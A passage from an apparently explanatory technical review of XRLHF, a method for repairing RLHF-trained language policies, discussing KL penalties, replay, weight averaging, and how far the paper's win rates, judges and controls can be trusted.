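Real training would probably not get that far, because the policy learns only from responses it samples and might never sample the nonsense. But a weak penalty can still make a model collapse in practice. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with PPO. With a KL weight below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the highest reward, typically with sudden refusals and unfinished sentences.

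A repair on about 150 prompts may be too short for the policy to lose variety. The eight sample answers that Liu and colleagues print are fluent, but there is only one per prompt from each repaired model, so they can't show whether variety was lost. A small KL penalty on the target prompts would be an easy precaution. It would also limit the divergence on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be the best predictor of forgetting.

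### Is some damage unavoidable?

The trade-off between the target and protected prompts must come from shared weights, because it would disappear if each set had its own. Its severity depends on how much the prompts share.

Suppose the model recommends a blazer 20% of the time for the interview and 10% of the time for a weekend with friends. Training can change two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. The log-odds of recommending a blazer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by u + v for the interview and by u for the weekend, so only u affects both prompts. The table compares three ways of raising the interview probability to 65%, which requires u + v = 2.

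| Case | u | v | Blazer for the interview | Blazer for the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 1 | 65% | 23% |
| Least change to the weekend answer | 0 | 2 | 65% | 10% |
| Model has no weight v | 2 | – | 65% | 45% |

Training on reward alone raises u and v equally, because both help equally with the interview answer. A penalty for changing the weekend answer discourages raising u, so training can raise v instead. But if the model has no v, no penalty will let training improve the interview answer without changing the weekend one.

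Liu and colleagues base their claim of unavoidable damage on the no free lunch theorem, without analysing shared weights. The theorem concerns averages over many problems. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely.

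A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the options gives another function in the set. If one reward function scores a blazer 2, jeans 1.2 and leggings 1, the set must also contain the five other ways of assigning those scores. But a repair uses one reward function, and nobody thinks all six assignments are equally likely to describe good interview clothes. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

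*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states that if a search algorithm does particularly well on one set of objective functions, it must do correspondingly poorly on all the others. This wording sounds closer to Liu and colleagues' claim, but the objective functions are different problems that an algorithm might face, not different prompts answered by one model.

The version for supervised learning doesn't support their claim either. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that no classifier beats random guessing on the test set when results are averaged over all possible labellings of the data. If that average described the protected prompts, the original policy's answers to them would be no better than random ones, and changing those answers would do no harm on average.

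Liu and colleagues' own results are also evidence against an unavoidable loss. For the PPO-trained opt-1.3B, GPT-4 preferred the repaired model on 79.1% of the target prompts and 70.8% of all 500 prompts. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of some degradation on the protected prompts. But 29.4% of the prompts were targets, so the win rate on the protected prompts must have been about

(70.8 − 0.294 × 79.1) / 0.706 = 67.3%

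The protected answers therefore got better on average, although some probably got worse. The penalty evidently did not hold them in place, or the win rate would have been close to 50%.

A model with no room for new information may have to lose some of what it knows to learn more. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Spanish with a KL penalty to preserve their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

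A small repair should rarely reach this limit. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store two to four bits per parameter, which gives opt-1.3B a capacity of at least 2.6 billion bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 16 bits to store. Memorising a new 100-token answer to each of 147 target prompts would therefore take about 235,000 bits, less than 0.01% of that capacity. Even a model with no spare capacity would have to lose very little of what it had stored. If a repair causes large side effects, the more likely reason is that training found a harmful way to improve the target answers when a less harmful one existed.

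### What the penalty leaves unprotected

The penalty in XRLHF covers between 353 and 379 prompts, depending on the model and dataset. If one request in a thousand concerns some subject, a random sample of 353 has a 70% chance of containing no request about it (0.999³⁵³ = 0.70). A missing subject may still be protected, because the shared weights that spread damage can also spread protection to similar prompts. But if no protected prompt resembles the weekend question, raising u incurs no penalty, and the probability of a blazer there could still rise to 23%.

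Developers could fill the protected set with the prompts closest to the targets, where side effects are most likely, and add a random sample of the rest. *SuRe* (2025) offers some evidence that such choices matter. It tested methods that mix old examples into training on a sequence of new tasks. When there were many tasks with little data for each, choosing the old examples to which the model assigned the lowest probability, instead of random ones, raised the average score from 69.1 to 72.1.

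The direction of the KL divergence also limits the protection. XRLHF uses the same direction as the RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), so losing a common good answer is penalized only slightly. The reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), grows without limit as a good answer's probability under π approaches zero, so it would probably better preserve a variety of good answers.

Liu and colleagues are also unclear about which prompts they used for the reward term. For opt-1.3B, their equation requires 147 target prompts for the reward and 353 protected prompts for the penalty. Their appendix instead describes the fine-tuning data as the 1,037 unlearned preference pairs plus the 353 protected prompts, 1,390 in total, and leaves out the target prompts.

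This may just be a loose count of the data used in unlearning and fine-tuning together. But if the experiments followed the appendix, the policy was trained on the prompts from the unlearned pairs, including the one about casual pants, with a reward model that may now prefer khakis. That would cause the side effect the equation is designed to avoid. The code submitted with the paper should show which prompts the experiments used.

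### Mixing in earlier data

Replay is an older way to protect a model's abilities. It mixes examples of what the model learned earlier into the new training. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its variant of PPO, called PPO-ptx, maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ SFT model) + γ × average log π(pretraining text)

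The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it was meant to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks, and setting its coefficient γ to zero gives ordinary PPO.

Most developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used text from a public web collection instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. They trained only small adapters, each less than 0.5% of its model's size.

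The table shows average results with and without replay, and with different weights for a KL penalty on the new task's prompts. The loss is measured on six general benchmarks, and the gain is the increase in similarity between the model's answers and reference answers.

| Replay | KL weight | Points lost on general benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
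| None | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| One web text per example | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| One web text per example | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| One web text per example | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

A penalty strong enough to stop the forgetting also removed much of the learning, because it applied to the prompts whose answers were supposed to change. Replay cut the forgetting by about two-thirds and hardly affected the learning. Adding a weak penalty to replay halved the remaining loss. For a repair, these results favour a strong penalty on the protected prompts and only a weak one on the targets:

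expected reward on targets − β₁ × KL on targets − β₂ × KL on protected prompts

Setting β₁ to zero gives XRLHF. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, however, so the best weights for reinforcement learning may be quite different.

Marek and colleagues also tested replay on a model already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To produce replay data, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. It wrote, among other things, the start of a medical paper, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. Their training loss was

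loss on Verilog + λ × KL(original model ‖ new model) on replay text

This penalty almost eliminated the losses on three general benchmarks. It worked equally well on text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. But when Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the OLMo text, as PPO-ptx does with pretraining text, it forgot more than it did without replay. They suggest that this forced the model to learn an unfamiliar kind of data, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions.

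The two studies disagree about which text to train on and how model size affects forgetting. Riemer and colleagues benefited from training on public web text but found text written by the model itself too uniform to help. Marek and colleagues may have avoided this problem by starting from an almost empty prompt. They found that larger models forgot less, while in Riemer and colleagues' experiments the loss without protection rose from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest. Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate using the 3B model and kept it for all sizes. It may have been too high for the larger models, since Marek and colleagues found that higher learning rates cause more forgetting.

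Training a model to match its own earlier predictions is a form of self-distillation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the term as any case in which the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with a different input. For the target prompts, a developer could ask the original policy the interview question with an added instruction to recommend formal clothes, then train it to give the same answer without the instruction. Because the model wrote these answers, training on them would probably cause less forgetting than training on answers from elsewhere.

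XRLHF's penalty already works like Marek and colleagues' replay, but it covers only a few hundred prompts. It needs no preference labels, so a developer could extend it to many thousands of user prompts. Some of the model's current answers to those prompts would be bad, and the penalty would tend to preserve them too, but the repair would at least not make them worse.

### Limiting the change directly

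With a fixed β̄, a developer chooses the price of changing protected answers and finds out afterwards how much they changed. The alternative is to choose the permitted change:

maximise expected reward on target prompts, subject to average KL on protected prompts ≤ ε

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into a training procedure. The policy maximises the reward minus λ × (KL − ε), and after each step the developer's program updates the multiplier:

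λ ← max(0, λ + η × (KL − ε))

where η is a step size. If ε is 0.01, η is 10 and the measured divergence is 0.03, λ rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. If the divergence falls below 0.01, λ falls and the policy gets more freedom. At any one moment this is the XRLHF objective with λ in place of β̄, but the program adjusts the price to meet the limit.

An average limit can still allow a serious side effect. With 353 protected prompts and a limit of 0.01, the divergences can add up to 3.53, which is enough for one answer to change completely while the other 352 stay the same. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this but would need many multipliers and accurate estimates of small divergences.

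Developers can also remove the harmful part of an update before applying it. Let g be the update that improves the target answers, and let h be the gradient of the log-probability of a protected answer. The corrected update is

g′ = g − (g · h / h · h) × h

which, to a first approximation, leaves that answer's probability unchanged. In the example with two weights, g is proportional to (1, 1), because u and v help equally with the interview, and h to (1, 0), because only u affects the weekend answer. The corrected update is (0, 1), so only v changes. Unlike the KL penalty, this correction works from the first step. A looser version makes the correction only when the update would lower the protected answer's probability.

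The correction is exact only for very small steps, and it needs a lot of memory when there are many protected answers. Storing one gradient for each of 353 answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters would take about 900 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Averaging them into a single gradient takes much less memory, but an update could then raise the probability of some protected answers and lower that of others without changing the average.

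### Averaging the old and new weights

The last method requires no change to the training. The developer finishes the repair, then mixes the weights of the original and repaired models:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × repaired weights

Lin and colleagues used this to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of earlier abilities during RLHF. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best of 32 sampled responses to each prompt, and tested it on common sense, reading comprehension and translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation got steadily worse. Every remedy they tried reduced these losses but also lowered the reward.

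At a given level of reward, averaging preserved more of the earlier abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, low-rank adapters and distillation. With PPO, it also did better than KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Replaying pretraining text preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but it did worse on the other two abilities, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was still too small a part of the pretraining data to cover everything worth preserving.

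It is less clear why averaging works so well. In the example with two weights, mixing the original and reward-only models equally gives u = v = 0.5, so the probability of a blazer is 40% for the interview and 15% for the weekend. Stopping the training halfway would give the same result, so any advantage of averaging over stopping early must come from more complicated interactions within a real network. Lin and colleagues propose that the two models rely on partly different features, and that combining them makes it less likely that all the features fail together. Their proof covers only a much simpler classifier, but based on it they expected the most benefit in the lowest layers, where different tasks have more in common. When they averaged only the first eight of 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.

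Lin and colleagues then gave three groups of layers different values of α and tested the result on Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The gain in win rate is small enough to be chance. They recommend an average α of 0.2, which in their formula keeps a fifth of the change made by RLHF. This value is a poor guide for a repair, which makes a much smaller change than RLHF and may need to keep most of that change.

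Averaging the weights only once, at the end of training, can also fail when training has done severe damage. In *ORBIT* (2026), fine-tuning language models to retrieve items badly damaged their ability to handle ordinary text. Only the methods that averaged the weights repeatedly during training kept the models useful for both retrieval and ordinary text.

A targeted repair should do much less damage, so averaging once may be enough. Averaging is also easy to try, because a developer can test many values of α without training again. But prompts used to choose α are no longer held out, so the final test needs a fresh set.

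## How much did repair improve on PPO and ReMax, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Liu and colleagues tested XRLHF on three small language models: OPT-1.3B, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. OPT and Pythia were trained for dialogue on the full-hh-rlhf dataset, while Pythia and Llama were trained to summarise Reddit posts on the TL;DR dataset. For each of these four combinations of model and task, Liu and colleagues trained one policy with PPO and another with ReMax, then repaired both, which gave eight repaired models. Each repair took its target and protected prompts from a set of 500 validation prompts.

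Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 read both answers to a prompt and choose the better one. They also scored each answer separately with a public reward model, using one model for dialogue and another for summaries. Neither reward model supplied the reward during training.

### Results on held-out prompts

The main test used held-out prompts from the two datasets' test sets. The table shows how often each policy beat the SFT model, in per cent, before and after the repair.

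| Model and task | Algorithm | Reward model as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, dialogue | PPO | 68.3 → 76.4 | 68.0 → 78.5 |
| OPT-1.3B, dialogue | ReMax | 70.6 → 77.2 | 66.9 → 76.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | PPO | 69.8 → 75.8 | 67.5 → 76.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue | ReMax | 71.4 → 79.3 | 66.8 → 80.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | PPO | 65.8 → 76.8 | 70.4 → 79.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | ReMax | 62.7 → 75.6 | 71.2 → 80.4 |
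| Llama-2-7B, summaries | PPO | 63.6 → 75.2 | 68.4 → 72.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | ReMax | 69.6 → 77.4 | 67.9 → 78.1 |

All 16 win rates rose. The average gain was 9.0 points with the reward models as judges and 9.3 points with GPT-4. Individual gains ranged from 4.1 to 13.3 points.

These figures compare each policy with the SFT model, so they don't show directly how often a repaired policy beats the original one. The Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate, because it treats the log-odds of winning as a difference in strength. For the PPO-trained OPT-1.3B, with the reward model as judge, the difference between the repaired and original policies is

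ln(0.764 / 0.236) − ln(0.683 / 0.317) = 1.175 − 0.768 = 0.407

Since σ(0.407) is 0.60, the repaired policy should beat the original on about 60% of held-out prompts. The average over all 16 comparisons is 61%, so about 39% of answers would be worse than before. Liu and colleagues also compared the repaired and original policies directly on the test sets, and the repaired ones did better.

### Results on target and protected prompts

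On the validation prompts, Liu and colleagues compared each repaired policy directly with the original. They published win rates for the target prompts and for all 500 prompts, but not for the protected prompts. We can calculate those from the other two with the same weighted average as before.

The table gives the win rates in per cent, first with the reward model as judge and then with GPT-4. The last column is calculated.

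| Repaired policy | Target prompts | All 500 prompts | Protected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, dialogue, PPO | 76.5 / 79.1 | 73.4 / 70.8 | 72 / 67 |
| OPT, dialogue, ReMax | 77.4 / 73.2 | 72.1 / 69.2 | 70 / 68 |
| Pythia, dialogue, PPO | 79.8 / 76.4 | 74.5 / 71.9 | 72 / 70 |
| Pythia, dialogue, ReMax | 80.1 / 81.3 | 78.6 / 72.4 | 78 / 69 |
| Pythia, summaries, PPO | 71.2 / 75.8 | 67.6 / 69.1 | 66 / 67 |
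| Pythia, summaries, ReMax | 68.6 / 74.2 | 62.4 / 70.5 | 60 / 69 |
| Llama, summaries, PPO | 76.6 / 80.4 | 73.0 / 74.1 | 72 / 72 |
| Llama, summaries, ReMax | 69.1 / 76.4 | 64.3 / 74.9 | 63 / 74 |

Liu and colleagues give only one share of bad answers for each combination of model and dataset, so the calculation assumes that it applies to both the PPO and ReMax policies. The two policies probably had different numbers of bad answers, but this matters little here. If the share for the PPO-trained OPT-1.3B were 20% or 40% instead of 29.4%, its protected win rate would be 72.6% or 71.3% instead of 72.1%.

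The win rate on protected prompts is above 50% for all eight models, so none of them showed, on average, the minor degradation that Liu and colleagues inferred. With the reward model as judge, the PPO-trained OPT-1.3B gave a better answer than before to about 254 of the 353 protected prompts and a worse one to about 99. An unchanged model would have given a worse answer to about half, or 176.

The results were very different when Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty on the protected prompts:

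| Repaired policy, no KL penalty | Target prompts | All 500 prompts | Protected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, dialogue, PPO | 88.2 / 84.1 | 43.7 / 39.2 | 25 / 21 |
| OPT, dialogue, ReMax | 82.8 / 89.5 | 49.2 / 36.6 | 35 / 15 |
| Pythia, dialogue, PPO | 87.3 / 89.0 | 50.8 / 45.5 | 37 / 29 |
| Pythia, dialogue, ReMax | 90.7 / 87.2 | 32.0 / 42.9 | 10 / 26 |
| Pythia, summaries, PPO | 92.4 / 89.3 | 38.2 / 32.4 | 19 / 13 |
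| Pythia, summaries, ReMax | 88.1 / 87.5 | 35.2 / 32.8 | 17 / 14 |
| Llama, summaries, PPO | 89.2 / 92.2 | 38.5 / 40.9 | 22 / 25 |
| Llama, summaries, ReMax | 86.6 / 89.4 | 33.4 / 37.9 | 16 / 21 |

For the PPO-trained OPT-1.3B, the penalty lowered the win rate on the target prompts by 12 points and raised it on the protected prompts from 25% to 72%. The share of bad answers matters more in this table, but even if that share were 20%, the win rate on the protected prompts without the penalty would be only 33%. This is the clearest result in the paper, because the differences are far larger than sampling error and appear in all eight models with both judges.

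It is less clear why the penalty improved the protected answers instead of leaving them unchanged. Perhaps it stopped the policy from overfitting to the target prompts but was weak enough to let it learn something that helped on nearly all prompts. Liu and colleagues report no held-out results without the penalty, so their experiments don't show how much it protects the answers to prompts it doesn't cover.

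The repaired policies won on an average of 71% of all the validation prompts and an estimated 61% of held-out prompts. Some of the improvement therefore seems specific to the prompts used in the repair, although the two figures come from different kinds of comparison.

### Would the bad answers have improved anyway?

Suppose the original policy usually recommends a blazer for the coffee-shop interview, but happened to recommend leggings when Liu and colleagues sampled its answer. The question then becomes a target prompt, and the next answer will probably be better even without repair. Results selected for being unusually bad tend to be followed by results closer to average, an effect called regression to the mean.

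The size of this effect depends on how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Imagine that an answer's score is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one fixed for each prompt and one that changes randomly with each sample, and that both have the same variance. If the recorded answer is z standard deviations above the average score, a fresh answer from the same model beats it with probability

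Φ(−0.577 × z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an answer one standard deviation below average, z is −1 and the probability is 72%. For the worst 29.4% of answers taken together, it is 74%. So an unchanged model could win 74% of the time on the target prompts, almost as often as the repaired OPT-1.3B did.

If the random part had only a quarter of the variance of the fixed part, the figure would be 65%. Liu and colleagues also subtracted the score of an SFT answer before choosing the targets. If that score varied randomly as much as the policy's, some prompts would become targets only because the SFT answer happened to score high, and the figure would be 70%.

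On the protected prompts, the bias works in the opposite direction. Their recorded answers were partly lucky, so fresh answers from an unchanged model would beat them only 40% of the time. The two biases cancel over all 500 prompts, because Liu and colleagues did not choose those 500 by answer quality. Selection therefore can't explain the overall win rate of 73.4%.

The bias affects the target figures only if the comparison reused the recorded answers. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they drew new ones from the original policy, but their results suggest that the bias was small. Under the equal-variance assumption, a repair that improved every answer by the same amount and won 73.4% of comparisons overall would beat the recorded answers on about 91% of the target prompts and 66% of the protected ones, but the actual figures were 76.5% and 72%. With the reward models as judges, the gap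 between target and protected prompts averaged only 6 points over the eight models. Either the comparison used new answers or the models' answers varied little, unless the repair helped the protected prompts more than the target prompts, which seems unlikely.

The published percentages also suggest repeated sampling. With one comparison for each of 500 prompts, every win would add 0.2 points and every win rate would end in an even digit, but 14 of the 32 win rates for all 500 prompts end in an odd digit. Counting ties as half a win would explain the odd digits but not GPT-4's 79.1% on 147 target prompts, because 116 wins give 78.9% and another half-win gives 79.3%. Liu and colleagues may have averaged over several answers per prompt, or the number of target prompts may have differed from 147.

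Selection of this kind cannot explain the held-out gains, because the test prompts were not picked for having bad original answers. The policy was also compared with the same SFT model before and after the repair.

### How large is the sampling error?

With 147 target prompts, a win rate of 76.5% has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. For all 500 prompts, the margin is about ±4 points. The target win rates are therefore clearly above 50%, but most of the differences between PPO and ReMax, or between one model and another, could be due to chance.

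The margin of error for the held-out results depends on how many test prompts each judge evaluated, which Liu and colleagues don't report. The dialogue test set has about 12,500 prompts. If the reward model judged them all, the margin for each win rate is under one point. GPT-4 costs more to run, and if it judged only 500 prompts, a gain would need to be about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 4.1-point gain for the PPO-trained Llama-2-7B would then be inconclusive. But all eight policies improved according to both judges, which would rarely happen by chance.

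These margins account only for the choice of prompts and answers. Repeating the repair with a different random seed would produce a slightly different policy, and the tables have no error bars to show how different. In the OLMo 2 experiments, such differences reached a point or more.

A developer has to choose the strength of the KL penalty and the number of unlearning steps, which can add another bias because the version that scores best in a test was probably lucky in that test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias, called the winner's curse, in language models that rewrote their own instructions. After each round, the system kept a new instruction only if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5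 points when it had 256.

According to Hu and Tang, luck is expected to raise the best score among equally good candidates by 1.03 standard deviations when there are four candidates and by 1.77 when there are 16. On 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a win rate near 50% is 2.2 points. If a developer tested 16 equally good repairs on the same 500 prompts and their errors were independent, the top scorer would therefore appear about 4 points better than it was. Similar repairs share some errors, which makes the effect smaller. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they chose their settings. If they chose them without looking at the test results, the held-out figures don't have this bias.

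### How good are the judges?

The evaluation used the same reward model to select the bad original answers and to score the repaired ones. If that model undervalues short answers, for example, short answers will be selected for repair, and making them longer will count as a success even if users preferred the short ones. The win rate on the target prompts therefore partly measures how well the repair fits this reward model's scoring.

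This overlap probably matters less on held-out prompts, because the public reward model only sorted 500 prompts into two groups, and a different model supplied the reward for training. The average gain was also about the same when measured with GPT-4, which was not used to choose the targets.

For summaries, the public reward model used as the judge was also trained partly on the same preference dataset as the reward model used in RLHF, so both may have learned from the same mislabelled pairs. This could make the repair look worse than it was, because the judge may give high scores to the mistakes that XRLHF tries to unlearn. The shared data could also hide any errors in the dataset that the repair left untouched.

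No human compared the repaired answers with the original ones. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GPT-4's judgements are consistent with people's, but even a judge that usually agrees with people can give a misleading win rate. Suppose a judge chooses the repaired answer with probability a when it really is better, and with probability b when it really is worse. If the true win rate is w, then

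observed win rate = a × w + b × (1 − w)

so w = (observed win rate − b) / (a − b)

If a judge makes random mistakes 20% of the time, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, and an observed win rate of 60% corresponds to a true one of 67%. Random mistakes pull the observed rate towards 50%, so they understate a real improvement. But if the judge favours the repaired model's style, so that a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the same observed 60% corresponds to a true win rate of 50%, which means no improvement. A bias of this size could explain the whole held-out gain of the typical repaired model, though both judges would have to share it.

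*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a similar bias-corrected estimate, with confidence intervals. The estimate uses a calibration set to measure the judge's errors, and the paper includes an algorithm for choosing which kinds of answers to put in that set. If the judge is accurate enough, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on human judgements alone.

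Calibration still takes a lot of human work. In the example of the style-biased judge, if people checked 100 comparisons in which the repaired answer is better and 100 in which it is worse, the corrected win rate would have a margin of error of about ±9 points, however many answers the AI judge assessed. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take about 2,000 human comparisons.

### What else could explain the gains?

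XRLHF had an advantage over plain PPO and ReMax because it received labels showing which of 500 answers were bad, and its policy then trained further. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra labels and point out that they cover less than 1% of the original training prompts. However, the labels for dialogue came from a public reward model that specialises in helpfulness and harmlessness and probably judges answers better than the reward models used in training. A fair baseline should get the same information and the same amount of extra training.

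A few additional repairs would show which part of the procedure is responsible for the gains:

| Control | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Repeat the repair with the original reward model | Does unlearning help? |
| Unlearn the same number of random pairs | Did the search find the right pairs? |
| Delete the selected pairs and retrain the reward model | Is unlearning as good as deletion? |
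| Continue PPO on random prompts for the same number of steps | Was the original policy undertrained? |
| Repair the model with randomly chosen targets | Do the labels of bad answers help? |

The most informative control would be to repeat the repair with the original reward model, using PPO on the same target prompts and the same penalty on the protected ones, but skipping the search and the unlearning. If the win rates stayed the same, the compute-heavy explanation step would be unnecessary. If they fell to 50%, the altered reward would be responsible for the improvement.

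Additional training alone might have helped. The protected answers improved almost as much as the target answers, although XRLHF applied the altered reward only to the targets. One would expect such a general improvement if the original policy had not finished learning.

Results from another study also suggest that the original policies were fairly weak. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), whose summarisation setup Liu and colleagues followed, also trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO on TL;DR. With GPT-4 as judge, that policy beat its SFT model 77.0% of the time, while EXO, the new algorithm proposed in the paper, reached 88.5%. The PPO policy in the XRLHF experiments won 70.4% of the time before repair and 79.2% after, so a better PPO run might have provided about three-quarters of the gain. The results are only roughly comparable because the studies used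 different data splits and SFT models, but they show why the comparison with continued PPO matters.

XRLHF's unlearning step could help by removing harmful preferences or by generally weakening the reward model's scores. Unlearning randomly chosen pairs would test these explanations more directly. In the OLMo 2 experiments, swapping the labels on random pairs reduced harmful answers by about a third, so an intervention on the wrong pairs can also look successful.

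*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about unlearning with GRPO. Some reward designs improved one behaviour while pushing the model towards new shortcuts, so a convincing result has to show which behaviour produced the better score. For XRLHF, a simple start would be to compare answer length, refusals and repeated text before and after the repair. Liu and colleagues print sample answers without the original policies' answers to the same prompts, so the samples don't show what changed.

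Liu and colleagues also tested each model only on the kind of task they had trained it for. A repaired dialogue model could have become worse at arithmetic or translation without any effect on the published figures. Evidence from other models suggests that this damage may be small. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Instruction-tuned models forgot little after a small amount of further training on reasoning. But that training had a different purpose and did not reverse any earlier preferences, so a repair needs its own capability tests.

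### Counting good answers that turn bad

Even a large average gain can hide harm to individual users. A negative flip is a case that the old model answered correctly and the new one does not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on updating image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases that the old model got right. If the old model gave good answers to 353 of 500 prompts and 30 of those answers turn bad, the rate is 6.0% by the older definition and 8.5% by the newer one. The newer definition is more useful for a repair because it measures the risk that a user who was getting a good answer will now get a bad one.

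Negative flips are common in ordinary model updates. Sheng and Lu tested five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The older models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems that counted for this test, and the newer ones failed on 10 to 17 of these. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, one older Qwen model chose the blue whale and its successor chose the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024) found flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. The rates were especially high for summaries because their continuous quality scores register even slight changes. For open-ended answers, a developer should therefore count only drops that cross a threshold or exceed a minimum size.

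Some flips happen by chance. On multiple-choice tests, a model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that flip in this way as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, the expected share is 0.3 / 3 × 0.3, or 3%. They subtract this share from the observed flips. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among the options.

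Open-ended answers have no fixed number of options, but a developer can sample the original policy twice to measure how many answers flip between good and bad by chance. Under the equal-variance assumption used for the target prompts, about 20% of the policy's good answers would be bad in the second sample, and 48% of its bad answers would be good. With 353 good answers and 147 bad ones, about 71 would flip in each direction without any repair. A repair that turned 100 bad answers good and 71 good answers bad would therefore have fixed about 29 answers beyond chance and caused no measurable damage.

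Several samples per prompt can reveal a decline that a single sample can miss. If a model solved a problem in all 16 attempts before an update and in only 12 after it, a single attempt would still succeed 75% of the time. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied how models lose the ability to solve some problems while they learn to solve others. During one training run, they retested problems that the model had previously solved in every attempt. It failed at least once in 269 of 1,275 cases (21%).

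That figure may itself reflect regression to the mean. The experiments usually used eight attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem 97% of the time will often succeed on all eight, but even if it hasn't changed, it has a 22% chance of failing at least once in the next eight. A controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues gives better evidence of real losses. They started from one checkpoint and returned to the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the more problems the model had stopped solving reliably.

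Sheng and Lu looked for an easily computed measure that could show which answers a repair had damaged. They tested several, including the new model's confidence and the KL divergence between the old and new models on each prompt. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of divergence more often helped on harder mathematics and code. No measure was best for every task or update. They also suggest sending risky prompts back to the old model. This could limit a repair's side effects, but a developer would still have to test how well the chosen measure identifies those prompts.

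### Designing a better test

A developer who wants to know whether a repair worked could proceed as follows:

1. Choose all the settings on the validation prompts and fix them before looking at any test results.
2. Collect new test prompts in separate groups: rephrased target prompts, similar prompts that need a different answer, ordinary user requests, and benchmarks of general abilities.
3. Draw two independent batches of answers from the original policy and one from the repaired policy, with several answers per prompt in each batch.
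4. Use the original policy's first batch to decide which prompts it answers well or badly, and compare its second batch with the repaired policy's answers.
5. Have two AI judges compare the answers in both orders without knowing which policy wrote them, and let people check a sample.
6. For each group, report the win rate, the share of good answers that turned bad and the share of bad answers that turned good.
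7. Repeat the repair and its controls with several random seeds.

In the coffee-shop repair, the question with "café" is one of the rephrased targets, and the question about a weekend with friends is one of the similar prompts that need a different answer.

A prompt may get into the "bad" group because its first batch of answers from the original policy was unlucky. The second batch from that policy corrects for this selection effect because it is a fair sample of how the policy usually answers the prompt. Comparing the two batches also shows how many flips to expect by chance.

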